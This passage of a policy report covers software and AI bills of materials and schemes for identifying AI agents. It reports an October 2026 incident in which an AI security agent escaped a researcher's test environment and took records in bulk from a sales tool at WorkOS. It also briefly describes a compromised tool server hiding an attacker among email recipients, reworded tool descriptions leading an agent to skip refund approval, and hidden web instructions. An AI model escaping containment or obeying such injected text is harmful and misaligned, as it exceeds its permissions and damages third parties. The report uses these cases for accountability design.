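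Under this minimum, the dental practice's SBOM could have omitted Log4j. The seller had to list only top-level dependencies, with enough detail for someone to trace the rest. In a blog post, Alrich (2022) argued that suppliers found it very hard to get information beyond the first layer. If a seller can obtain dependency lists for 80% of the components at each layer, and the gaps are unrelated, it will identify 80% of the components in the second layer, 64% in the third and 51% in the fourth.

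The main federal purchasing rules that followed, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2022 and 2023, told agencies to obtain attestations from their software suppliers. An attestation is a signed statement that a supplier has followed government guidance on secure development. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the rules also told CISA to set up a central repository for these statements. An official could not have used such a repository to find Log4j, because an attestation does not list what a supplier's products contain.

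OMB cancelled both sets of instructions on 23 January 2026. The administration had already withdrawn a plan to add the collection of attestations to federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB criticizing the old rules as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

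In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disputed the claim that attestation was a burden, writing that SAFECode, the software security industry group he leads, had not found it especially burdensome. The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. Firms with mature security programmes could probably sign easily, though a small supplier might find it harder. The criticism that the process was unproven is more difficult to answer, because a signature does not show that the software became safer.

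Federal agencies can still use a contract term to require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request, but OMB leaves the choice to them. For cloud platforms, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) specifies that such a term should cover the software running in the production environment.

Official expectations of what an SBOM contains have become stricter. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 other US and foreign bodies, raises the number of fields from seven to 17. The new fields include the component's licence, the tool that produced the list and a digital signature. An SBOM should now include all transitive dependencies, so Log4j should appear however deep it is in the dependency tree. SBOM authors must also distinguish between information they do not know and information they are withholding.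 But the document creates no legal duty, as TechInformed notes in *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to provide an SBOM in their technical documentation. This requirement does not by itself give customers the SBOM or create a database that an authority could search during an emergency.

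### Why two lists of the same program can differ

Few suppliers could compile an SBOM of a large program by hand, so they use software called a generator. TechInformed describes a 2023 study in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that ran six generators on 26 open-source Java projects. The generators could produce different sets of dependencies for the same project. The study covered only Java and particular versions of the tools, and it predates the new minimum elements. Its results are still a reason not to assume that an automatically generated list is correct.

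Two generators can disagree even when both work properly. Suppose one reads the booking program's source code before the seller builds the finished product. It lists the web framework, the report builder and a testing tool that the programmers use but do not ship. The other examines the finished product and lists the web framework, the report builder, the font library and Log4j. Together the lists name five components besides the booking program itself, but only two appear on both. CISA now asks authors to state at which stage they generated the list, which would help a buyer understand the difference.

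CISA also considers SBOM data much more reliable than it was in 2021. It removed the old standard's wording about tolerating mistakes, reasoning that recipients can now expect accurate data. It gives no error rates to support this, and the standard does not cover methods for checking accuracy and completeness.

The new technical fields would not reveal that the seller forgot to include Log4j. A digital signature lets the dental practice confirm only that the seller signed the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, lets the practice confirm only that a component is the file described in the SBOM.

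### How much an incomplete list helps

A hypothetical example shows why omissions matter. An organisation has 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain Log4j, and inspecting a program by hand takes three hours.

| SBOMs available | Programs identified at once | Hours needed to inspect the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 |
| SBOMs that reveal 80 of the 100 | 80 | 2,760 |
| SBOMs known to be complete | 100 | 0 |

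Incomplete SBOMs are still useful in the first days of an emergency. With them, engineers can start repairing 80 programs immediately, whereas finding that many by inspecting programs in random order would take about 2,400 hours. But the other 920 programs include 20 vulnerable ones, and engineers would have to inspect nearly all 920 to find them, so the full search takes almost as long as it would without SBOMs.

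The organisation could skip the remaining inspections only if it trusted that a component missing from the list is also missing from the program. CISA wants SBOMs to be good enough for this. But without a way to test whether an SBOM is complete, the organisation cannot tell whether the second or third row of the table describes its situation.

A second generator could reduce omissions. If it also found 80 of the 100 programs and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the two together would find about 96. They would find fewer if both missed the same kind of component, such as code copied from another project. CISA advises authors to list copied code as a dependency, but a generator may not recognise it. Copying is also common among people who build AI agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that 10.1% of the agent configuration files in a sample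 from public code repositories were exact duplicates across independent repositories.

### Searching every list at once

An organisation can have accurate SBOMs and still be unable to search them quickly. If it has 1,000 SBOMs stored as attachments in different people's email, and each takes ten minutes to find and open, a search will take about 167 hours. Once they are in a database, a search should take seconds.

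The database can still miss a component that suppliers list under different names, so SBOMs need common identifiers, much as financial reports need the Legal Entity Identifier. CISA now asks for at least one widely used identifier per component but acknowledges that no universal system exists yet. It has also replaced the "supplier" field with "producer", because people disagreed about whether "supplier" meant the firm that made a component or the one that distributed it.

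To search for Log4j across many organisations, an authority would need SBOMs showing which products contain it and an inventory from each organisation showing which products that organisation uses. Suppose 500 organisations each use 1,000 products from a common pool of 5,000. If every organisation filed an SBOM for each product it used, the authority would receive 500,000 files, most of them duplicates. If the producers filed the SBOMs instead, the authority would need only 5,000, plus the 500 inventories. Separate versions would add files, but each producer would still file each version only once.

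A central database of software inventories could help attackers, as any dependency map could, but an authority could limit that risk by leaving the inventories with the organisations. After a discovery like the Log4j vulnerability in December 2021, the authority would publish a list of affected products, and each organisation would check its own inventory. The authority would not learn who was affected unless the organisations replied.

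Cloud services are harder to cover because they change often. A supplier that updates its service ten times a day would produce 3,650 SBOMs a year, and CISA accepts that exchanging that many could overwhelm both suppliers and customers. It suggests letting customers retrieve a snapshot automatically. Many AI agents run as cloud services, and an investigator who asked for a current SBOM a week after a failure could receive a list of software that was not running when the failure occurred. Suppliers would therefore have to keep old SBOMs and record the dates each applied. Separate guidance from the G7 countries covers lists of models and datasets.

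### Mandates, users and checks

Supporters of SBOMs can reasonably reply to the record so far that the lists were new when the Log4j flaw appeared, and that the tools for making and reading them have improved since. CISA describes SBOMs as a necessary step that will not resolve every problem, and argues that an organisation with them can respond to a new flaw much faster than one without. It does not cite measurements of the difference. The claim is plausible when someone already knows which component to look for, but an SBOM helps much less before anyone has discovered the flaw.

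There is also a case for requiring SBOMs before they are very good. Customers have little reason to buy search tools while few suppliers provide lists, and suppliers have little reason to improve lists that no customer opens. A mandate could break this deadlock, and customers who used the lists would find mistakes that suppliers could then correct. But suppliers could also end up producing files only to satisfy a contract, in which case OMB's complaint about software accounting would be fair.

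The Log4j experience supports requiring inventories as a way to find a known component faster, provided somebody tests them. An authority could run a drill in which it examines 50 programs itself, chooses a harmless component that all of them contain, and asks the organisations that use them to find every copy by the next day. If they found 45, the inventories would have worked in 90% of cases. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. But the authority could investigate each of the five failures to find out whether the supplier had left the component out of the inventory, the database had failed to match its name, or nobody had looked.

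## Bills of materials for AI: naming the model, its version and its settings

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can list every library in an AI agent's software and still omit the model that chooses the agent's actions. The model often runs on its provider's computers, and the agent's software contains only the model's name and an address for calling it. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) extends the SBOM to models, datasets, instructions and settings. If a supplier moves its agents from one model to another, the AI BOM should change even if the libraries stay the same.

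### What the standard formats record

According to CISA, the two widely used SBOM formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both can describe AI components. SPDX has one profile for models, which covers their architecture, training, performance and dependencies, and another for datasets. In January, SPDX (2026) released for review a candidate for its next version that also covers services. That matters for agents because many of them use a model rented as a service.

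CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the SBOM-checking tool sbomqs, attaches the training details to that component in a "model card" and lists datasets as separate components.

Suppliers also need to know which of the fields in these formats to fill in. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI. It covers the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, it includes the name, version, producer, date of the last update, lineage (the earlier models it was made from) and a hash, or fingerprint, of the model file. The list is voluntary, and CISA added no AI fields to the general SBOM standard it published two months later.

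A supplier can follow the G7 list and still reveal little about a closed model, whose producer keeps the model file private. The supplier should write "unknown" for the version if the producer doesn't give one, and for the hash if the supplier can't access the file, so the entry could contain only a product name and two unknowns.

The list also leaves out much of what distinguishes agents from other AI systems. It has no element for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Tools can appear under infrastructure or data flows, but no element covers what each tool may do. The group considered adding an agent's level of autonomy but decided against it, noting that countries might deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

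### Two proposals for agents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would fill some of these gaps. It requires the name and version of the model and of each tool server, along with the source and hash of the system prompt. The hash lets an outsider see that the prompt has changed without reading it. A hash of the agent's starting memory is optional.

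Chu describes an incident in which a compromised tool server added an attacker as a hidden recipient of the emails an agent sent. Chu argues that such attacks are "structurally undetectable" without an Agent Bill of Materials, but this goes too far, because someone could find the extra recipient in the mail logs. The bill of materials would have revealed the change only if it included a hash of the server's code. When a tool runs on its owner's computers, the deployer can hash only the tool's published description, which an attacker can leave unchanged.

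The Agent Bill of Materials is still a concept. Chu released a template and a program that checks records against it, but no prototype that compiles a record from a working agent. *AgentFlow* (2026) attempts something similar by analysing an agent's source code to identify, for example, the tools it can call. This method depends less on suppliers' declarations, but the code cannot show what a remote tool server will offer later.

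*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording how a tool server describes its tools, because the model uses those descriptions to choose which tools to call. Suppose a server changes a description from "issue a refund after a person approves it" to "issue a refund when the customer asks". The agent may start issuing refunds without approval, even though every component still has the same version number.

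*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) focuses on what an agent may do. Its record includes how far the agent can act without a person, what its tools can change, which credentials it holds, what it remembers and which actions need approval. The record refers to an existing SBOM or AI BOM for the components.

Dutta and Moharir tested AgentRiskBOM by writing records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They also compiled 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked which record formats had the fields a reviewer would need to notice each category of risk. AgentRiskBOM had them for every applicable category, compared with 20.9% for an AI BOM and 10.5% for an SBOM. But they designed its fields with such risks in mind, so the perfect score shows little more than that the format covers what they intended. They did not test whether using the records prevents attacks.

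In another test, they made 33 artificial changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified all of them. The software compares two versions of a record, so it would miss a tool that a deployer added without updating the record.

Their risk score is less reliable than the fields it is calculated from. Two scoring formulas ranked the 13 agents in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave only six of them (46%) the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High". Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first and warn against using it as a certificate. An authority would do better to collect the underlying facts, such as whether an agent can send money without approval.

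### When are two agents using the same model?

All of these records need to identify the model, but its name alone may not be enough. The table uses invented names to show how two deployments of "model M" can differ.

| What can differ | Example | Can a customer of a closed model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Family | M | Yes |
| Dated version | M-2026-08 | Yes, if the provider publishes it |
| Alias | M-latest, which points to the newest version | It sees the name, but may miss a move to a new version |
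| Weights | The file of numbers that training produced | No |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on past refund requests | Only if it ordered the training or the provider discloses it |
| Numerical compression | Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | Usually not |
| System prompt | "Never refund more than €100" | It sees its own prompt, but not text the provider adds |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.5 | It sees the settings it chooses |
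| Provider's filters | A check that blocks card numbers | Only through their effects |

Compressing a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits makes it cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy usually behaves much like the original, but the rounding can change an answer when the model gives two options nearly equal probability.

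Sampling settings can change what an agent does even when the weights are identical. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and other software picks one. Suppose that on a borderline refund request the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent approves 60% of such requests. At 0.5, the share is:

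0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 69%

If the software always picks the most likely word, the agent approves every request. An investigator who knew only the model's version could not explain why two shops treated the same request differently.

### Hashes and signed statements

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compute a hash of them. If two firms get the same hash, they almost certainly have the same file. But the hash changes completely if someone alters even one weight, so it cannot show that two files are closely related.

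Suppose ten firms use one open model. Four run the original file, three run a compressed copy, two run a different compressed copy, and one has fine-tuned the model. An authority that counted hashes would find four models and calculate a concentration index of:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

All ten depend on the same original model, so its index is 1. The lineage entry in the G7 list would let the authority connect the four files, provided whoever made each copy filled it in.

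A customer of a closed model has no file to hash. Chu therefore suggests that the provider issue a signed certificate linking the model's name to a particular version at a particular address. This resembles the certificate that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. In practice, it could work like this:

1. The provider computes the hash of the weights behind M-2026-08.
2. It signs a statement that gives the name, the address customers call, the hash and the period during which the statement applies.
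3. The agent's supplier includes the statement in its AI BOM.
4. Anyone with the provider's public key can check the signature.

Two records with the same hash refer to the same file, and the hash does not disclose the weights. If a cloud company runs its own copy of M, it would have to sign the statement about what it runs, because the developer may not know.

A certificate for M-2026-08 does not help much if the agent calls M-latest. The provider would also have to return the dated version name with each reply, and the agent's software would have to save it. This would add little to each reply, and investigators could then see when an agent changed versions.

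Customers also have to trust the provider, as Chu accepts. A provider short of computers could quietly run a more compressed copy of the model than the one it had certified. An inspector could compute the hash inside the provider's data centre, and a legal penalty would discourage false statements. Chu also says that someone would still have to write the full specification and set up a certification body.

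The provider's filters need an entry too, since a change to a filter can stop an agent from working even when the model's weights stay the same. A provider may not want to describe its filters publicly, because the description would help people evade them. It could instead give each filter setup a meaningless code, such as F-88, and change the code whenever it changed the filters. Customers would then know when the filters had changed without learning what the change was.

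### A full record for one agent

Suppose the Irish retailer from the earlier example buys a refund agent from supplier S. A complete record might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund assistant, release 31 | S |
| Deployer and supplier | The LEIs of the retailer and S | Public LEI records |
| Name the agent calls | M-latest | S |
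| Version that answers | M-2026-08 | Provider |
| Weights | Hash 7b2e…, from a signed statement | Provider |
| Fine-tuning | None | Provider |
| Compression | Withheld | Provider |
| System prompt | Hash 9c41…; S's template 12 with the retailer's changes | S and the retailer |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | S |
| Provider's filters | F-88 | Provider |
| Memory | Customer notes, deleted after 90 days; starting hash 03da… | S |
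| Order database | Version 2.1; can read orders | The retailer |
| Payment service | Version 5.0; can refund up to €100; description hash e61f… | Payment service |
| Approval | An employee approves refunds above €100 | The retailer |
| Record applies from | 14 September 2026, 09:00 | S |

No single organisation could complete this record. S knows how it built the agent, but five entries about the model and its filters depend on the provider, and only the retailer knows whether an employee really checks the larger refunds. If the retailer had to fill in all 15 entries, it would mostly copy what S had told it.

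The word "withheld" beside compression is also useful because it shows an investigator that the provider has the information and can be asked for it. Customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential information, according to CISA. They could apply the same test to a bill of materials for AI.

The hash of the system prompt could help an authority find shared instructions. Madatha found that in 75.5% of pairs of identical agent configuration files in public code repositories, the two files belonged to different organisations. If a popular file contained a harmful instruction, the authority could search for its hash and find every exact copy on record without reading anyone's prompt. The search would miss a copy in which someone had changed a comma. It would also miss the retailer's prompt if the harmful text came from S's template, because the retailer's changes would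 have produced a new hash. Recording separate hashes for the template and the changes would solve this second problem.

### One name for two models, two names for one

Suppose the authority has records for four agents. The provider of M is rolling out its August version region by region, so M-latest points to different versions in different places. Two suppliers also sell M under their own product names.

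| Agent | Model name in the record | Version actually running |
|---|---|---|
| A | M-latest | M-2026-03 |
| B | M-latest | M-2026-08 |
| C | ShopHelp 3 | M-2026-08 |
| D | Cloud Assist | M-2026-08 |

The provider discovers that the August version sometimes reads the date 03/09 as 9 March instead of 3 September, so agents reject refunds that are still within the time limit. If the authority searches its records for M-latest, it will find A and B, but only B has the fault. The search will miss C and D, which also have it.

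The suppliers may have filled in every field truthfully, since A and B do call the model by the name M-latest, and C's deployer did buy a product named ShopHelp 3. To find B, C and D, the authority would need every record to include the model's dated version or the hash of its weights.

The error also affects measures of concentration, and the result depends on what the authority counts:

| What the authority counts | Groups | Concentration index |
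|---|---|---|
| Names in the records | 2, 1, 1 | 0.375 |
| Dated versions | 3, 1 | 0.625 |
| Model families | 4 | 1 |
| Complete configurations | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that each agent has its own prompt or settings. Complete configurations are almost useless for measuring concentration, because nearly every agent will have a different one. With 1,000 agents, the index would be 0.001 even if they all ran on M.

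### How precise the identifier should be

To trace a fault, an authority needs an identifier precise enough to separate the agents with the fault from those without it. The dated version is enough to trace the misread dates. If the fault came from a compressed copy of the model, the authority would also need to know how it was compressed. If a new filter had started blocking valid refunds, it would need the filter code.

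The right level for measuring concentration depends on which failure the authority is worried about. An outage at the provider could stop all four agents, whichever version they use, so for outages the authority should count by provider. A flaw found only in the August version would affect three of them, so for such flaws it should count by version. It can reasonably count by model family for mistakes that successive versions are likely to share because the provider trained them on similar data, although a family name alone doesn't show how similar two versions are.

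It is better to record the precise version and link it to the family and provider. A computer can group M-2026-03 and M-2026-08 under M for a broader count, but it cannot recover the versions from a record that contains only "M". The links also need maintenance. If another company fine-tunes M into a new model with its own family name, somebody has to record that the new model depends on M, because the name doesn't show it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows a record to list several producers of one model, including companies that only fine-tuned it, which would help in tracking these dependencies.

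Precise details are harder to get for closed models because the provider has to cooperate. An authority starting from nothing could first ask for the provider, model family and dated version. These three entries would solve most of the problem in the four-agent example. Hashes, compression and filter codes matter mainly in investigations, so providers could keep them and supply them on request.

### When to write a new record

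CISA asks for a new SBOM with each version or update of a program. The same rule works for an agent's model, tools and instructions, but not for its memory. Suppose that in one year the refund agent's model version changes four times, its tools change six times and its prompt changes 12 times, which makes 22 new records. If the agent also saves 250 customer notes a day, counting each note as an update would add 91,250 records a year, nearly all of them almost identical.

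A workable rule would require a new record after any change to:

- the model version, fine-tuning, compression or provider's filters
- the system prompt or sampling settings
- a tool, its description or its permissions
- the rules on approval, or on what the agent keeps in memory

The notes themselves could stay in the agent's activity log. A false note can mislead an agent for weeks, but an investigator would look for it in the log and would learn little from thousands of copies of the agent's configuration.

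The permissions entry is especially important because an increase in permissions can look trivial. Dutta and Moharir use the term "authority drift" for changes in what an agent can do while its model and code stay the same. If the retailer raised the refund limit from €100 to €10,000, an SBOM would not change.

Several of these changes happen without any action by the deployer. The provider can move M-latest to a new version, and the owner of a tool server can rewrite a description. S's software could catch both by comparing the version returned with each answer against the record and hashing the tool descriptions every time it connected to the server. If either had changed, it would start a new record and alert the retailer. It could do the same for filters only if the provider also returned the filter code.

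As with SBOMs for cloud services, S would need to keep its old records and their dates. If a customer complained in October about a refund the agent had refused on 13 September, the record above would not apply, because it began the next morning. The previous record might show that the agent was still running the March version. If so, the August version's trouble with dates could not explain the refusal.

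## National and technical schemes for identifying AI agents

A bill of materials describes how a supplier built an agent, but it does not help a courier company find out whose agent sent it a booking. The booking would have to carry an agent identifier, which is a code or credential that names the agent (or one running copy of it) and links it to a responsible party. Researchers proposed such identifiers in 2024, and by late 2026 governments and internet companies were working on several competing schemes.

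### What the code names

Suppose supplier S sells its refund assistant to 400 shops, including the Irish retailer. A code on one of the assistant's requests could name any of the following:

| What the code names | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The refund assistant that S sells to all 400 shops | Which supplier to call |
| A deployment | The retailer's installation of the assistant | Which firm put it to use |
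| A running copy | The copy that handled one refund on Tuesday | Which actions belong together |
| A person | The employee or customer for whom the copy acted | Who gave the instruction |

A regulator counting agents needs a code for each deployment, while someone investigating one mistaken refund needs a code for the running copy involved. The retailer's LEI would serve neither purpose because all its agents share it.

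*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for running copies of AI systems, called instances. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The proposed identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, such as S-refund:88213. It also links to information such as the system's documentation and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to that aircraft's maintenance history.

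Online services already issue access codes to programs that call them, but each code usually works at only one service. If the retailer's assistant malfunctions and floods a courier and a payment service with requests, each can block the code it issued. But neither service can tell that the other has the same problem, and the assistant can still reach a third. If the assistant presented the same identifier everywhere, the company running it would receive two complaints about the same instance and could shut it down.

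In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's identifying code from the claims it might lead to. "Identity binding" means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent or its actions. The name can remain private, much as a number plate identifies a car's owner only to someone with access to the registry. "Certification" adds claims about the agent, for example that a person regularly reviews what it does.

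Such claims can mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. They cite Edelman, who found in 2009 that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Certificates for agents could have the same problem if dishonest operators are the most eager to get them.

### Copied, merged and short-lived agents

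Software can be copied instantly, which makes an agent harder to identify than a person. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identifiers to work for agents whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and to track an agent's ancestry when someone copies it, splits it into different versions or merges it with another.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested rules for several of these cases:

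| What happens | Which code applies | What it links to |
|---|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session | The old code | |
| A session splits into two branches | A new code for each branch | The original session |
| Several instances combine into one | A new code | Each of the instances |
| Someone fine-tunes the system | A new code for the system | The original system |

They would also change the system's code when its underlying model changes. This would split one deployment's history across several codes, so somebody would have to keep a record of the links between them.

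*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly proposes a separate code for every copy of an agent, because a copy's memory and behaviour can diverge from the original's. It also proposes a new code for each run of a short-lived agent, even if the run lasts only seconds.

The links matter when a mistake spreads through copying. Suppose a refund agent saves a false note at 10:00 that customers never need a receipt. At 10:05 it creates ten copies, and each of those creates ten more:

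1 + 10 + 100 = 111 instances

An investigator needs links between the codes to see that the 111 agents are related and to find the other 110 from the first. The links also need timestamps, because a copy made at 9:55 would not have the false note.

A user can easily break the chain. Chan and colleagues note that someone could paste text from an old session into a new one, or combine two agents on their own computer without the companies that run them knowing. A company could look for similarities between its users' sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

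Registering every instance centrally would also take a lot of data. If the retailer handled 10,000 requests a day and used one main agent and three helpers for each, it would need 40,000 codes a day, or 14.6 million a year. That is more than four times the number of active LEIs in the world.

It would be simpler to register the retailer's deployment once and let the retailer number its own copies. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, and recommends being able to map one to the other. The courier would store both parts of a code such as retailer-refunds:88213. An investigator could look up the first part in a public registry but would need the retailer's records to understand the second.

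### Singapore and names based on internet domains

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as shop.example into the numerical address of a computer. Only the holder of a domain name, or someone acting for the holder, should be able to change its DNS records, so a record can show that the holder vouches for an agent.

Singapore is exploring whether DNS could be used to identify agents across platforms, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority is working on this with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that in October 2026 the companies demonstrated a system for verifying agents during transactions between independent platforms.

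The government has not decided whether to build a national registry. Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed one in November 2026 that would let anyone check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government would first see what worked in practice, then provide common infrastructure where industry could not.

AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes two narrower projects already under way in Singapore. The financial regulator is developing a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep a record for auditors. The government's technology agency is building an internal registry that lists the AI agents in public bodies and the officers responsible for those agents. That registry should be easier to complete than a national one, because the government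 can order its own agencies to use it.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open standard that also uses DNS. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, helped develop it, and the non-profit Linux Foundation adopted it as a project on 10 November 2026. GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) lists seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations. If the retailer used ANS, its agent's name might be ans://v1.0.0.refunds.shop.example, which includes a software version and the retailer's domain.

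In conference slides, GoDaddy (2026) describes four steps, which would work roughly like this for the retailer:

1. The retailer registers the agent's name, its address and a public key, a number that others can use to check the agent's signatures.
2. A courier that wants to deal with the agent looks up the name and receives the address and a description of what the agent can do.
3. The courier checks the agent's certificate, which links the name to the key, much as a browser checks a website.
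4. The two connect securely.

GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes adding public logs to this process so that outsiders could notice suspicious changes. But the system is young, and according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, a Cloud Security Alliance review in June 2026 found that the sample software for ANS used mock cryptography. Such code can demonstrate the steps but does not protect against an impostor.

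In DNSid, a rival proposal that focuses on ownership, the owner publishes a signed record under the agent's domain name. *DNSid* (2026) argues that without a lasting record of ownership, investigators can lose track of who is accountable when an agent moves to another platform or its credentials change.

An incident in October 2026 shows both the need for these proposals and their limits. An AI security agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and took records in bulk from a sales tool at WorkOS, a company that makes login software. CircleID reports that WorkOS could not find the agent's owner until the researcher read about the incident and came forward. A code could have led WorkOS to the researcher sooner, but only if the researcher had registered the agent and the agent had presented the code during the intrusion. Services can require a code from agents that use their normal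 access points, but an agent that gets in another way can avoid presenting one.

Domain records may also miss changes in who controls an agent. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) imagines a supplier that buys a company's purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain name, and makes it recommend the supplier's products. Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes that ANS lets customers verify whether ownership has changed. But if the supplier bought the whole firm that runs the agent, that firm would still hold the domain. Customers would learn of the sale only if someone were required to record the new parent company.

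Competing standards add to the difficulty. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* describes a third DNS proposal, DNS-AID, which helps agents find each other. In slides for a June 2026 workshop, Williams (2026) counted 18 relevant drafts at the International Telecommunication Union and noted many at other standards bodies. If the retailer's agent has one code under ANS and another under a national scheme, a dependency map generated by software will show it as two agents unless a record links the two codes.

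### Estonia's agent codes and China's standard

Estonia's government has drafted a bill that would let a person register an "agent code" for use when an AI agent acts for them. The code would go into a central database, where others could check whom the agent was acting for. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, the government first planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but has since limited the scheme to private individuals, with one agent each.

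The agent code would be useful when an agent uses a service in its owner's name. ERR News describes an Estonian e-resident who uses Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally enters his security codes. With an agent code, the tax authority could tell which actions came from the person and which from software. But the scheme would not cover the retailer's refund agent. It is also voluntary for both people and services, so the tax authority could not assume that a request without an agent code came from a person.

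Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone achieves nothing if the agent has no strong way to prove its identity. Estonians prove their identity with an ID card and PIN or an equivalent, so an agent with all of its owner's permissions but weaker protection would lower security.

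Anyone who has seen a registered code can copy it. A more secure system would also give the agent a secret key. The tax authority would send a random number, the agent would sign it with the key, and the authority would check the signature against the registered public key. Someone who had copied only the code could not produce the signature.

Thieves can also steal keys, so issuers need a way to cancel them. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes short-lived certificates that the issuer can also revoke. If a certificate lasts 24 hours and someone steals its key at a random time, the key remains useful for 12 hours on average unless someone notices the theft. Ten-minute certificates reduce this to five minutes but need 144 renewals a day. Frequent renewal doesn't help much if the thief still controls the computer that receives the new keys.

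None of this protects against an attacker who tricks the agent with hidden instructions on a web page. The agent would still have the right code and key, and its signature would be valid.

The Estonian minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, told critics that a working group was developing the technical solution in parallel, and that changing the law first would avoid delays later. If the technology proved too complicated or expensive, the state could drop the scheme with little loss. That is a fair defence of a voluntary law, but it doesn't address the worry that people might trust a code with weak security. The Government Office approved the bill by the deadline, but no ministry did. The government hoped to send it to parliament by early November 2026.

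China is developing a national standard for connecting AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, the standard has seven parts and includes a unified system for managing agents' identities, which could make it easier to join records from different firms. The article does not specify who would issue or revoke identities, or whether the standard would be compulsory. These details will determine how fully the standard could be used to map connections between agents.

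### A different code for each company

If an agent shows everyone the same code, others can track it by comparing records. The courier, the payment service and the warehouse, for example, could follow the retailer's assistant from one to the next. To prevent this, Hadfield and colleagues propose pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which are different for each party the agent deals with. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 and relies partly on existing standards, but it is not a working scheme.

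The retailer would prove its own identity to an independent registry and register its assistant there. The assistant might then show the code K41 to the courier, P77 to the payment service and W93 to the warehouse. The courier would see K41 every time, so it could recognise the assistant and block it if necessary, but it could not tell from the codes that K41 and P77 belonged to the same agent. The registry could trace all three codes to the retailer.

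The registry could generate each code by putting the assistant's number and the other company's name through a mathematical function with a secret key. The same inputs always give the same code, but nobody without the key can work out the inputs from the code.

Each company would choose how much to check. For a small order, the courier might ignore the code or only confirm that it exists. Before a large transfer, a bank could ask for proof of the agent's authority or for the name of its principal, the person or company it acts for. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it through a legal process if an agent caused harm.

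The codes don't fully prevent services from linking an agent's activities. If one agent pays for an order at 14:03:07 and what appears to be another agent books a delivery for the same amount of goods two seconds later, the payment service and the courier can guess that they are the same agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal its user.

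The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Agent Name Service | Estonia's agent code | Pairwise identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the code? | The owner chooses a name; certificate authorities vouch for the key | The state, when a person registers | An independent registry |
| What does it link to? | A domain name and software version | A private individual | A person or company, known to the registry |
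| How do others check it? | Through DNS and a certificate | In a central database; the method of authentication is undecided | By asking the registry |
| How could someone revoke it? | By cancelling the certificate or removing the DNS record | The technical design is unfinished | The registry could stop confirming it |
| Is it compulsory? | No | No | No |

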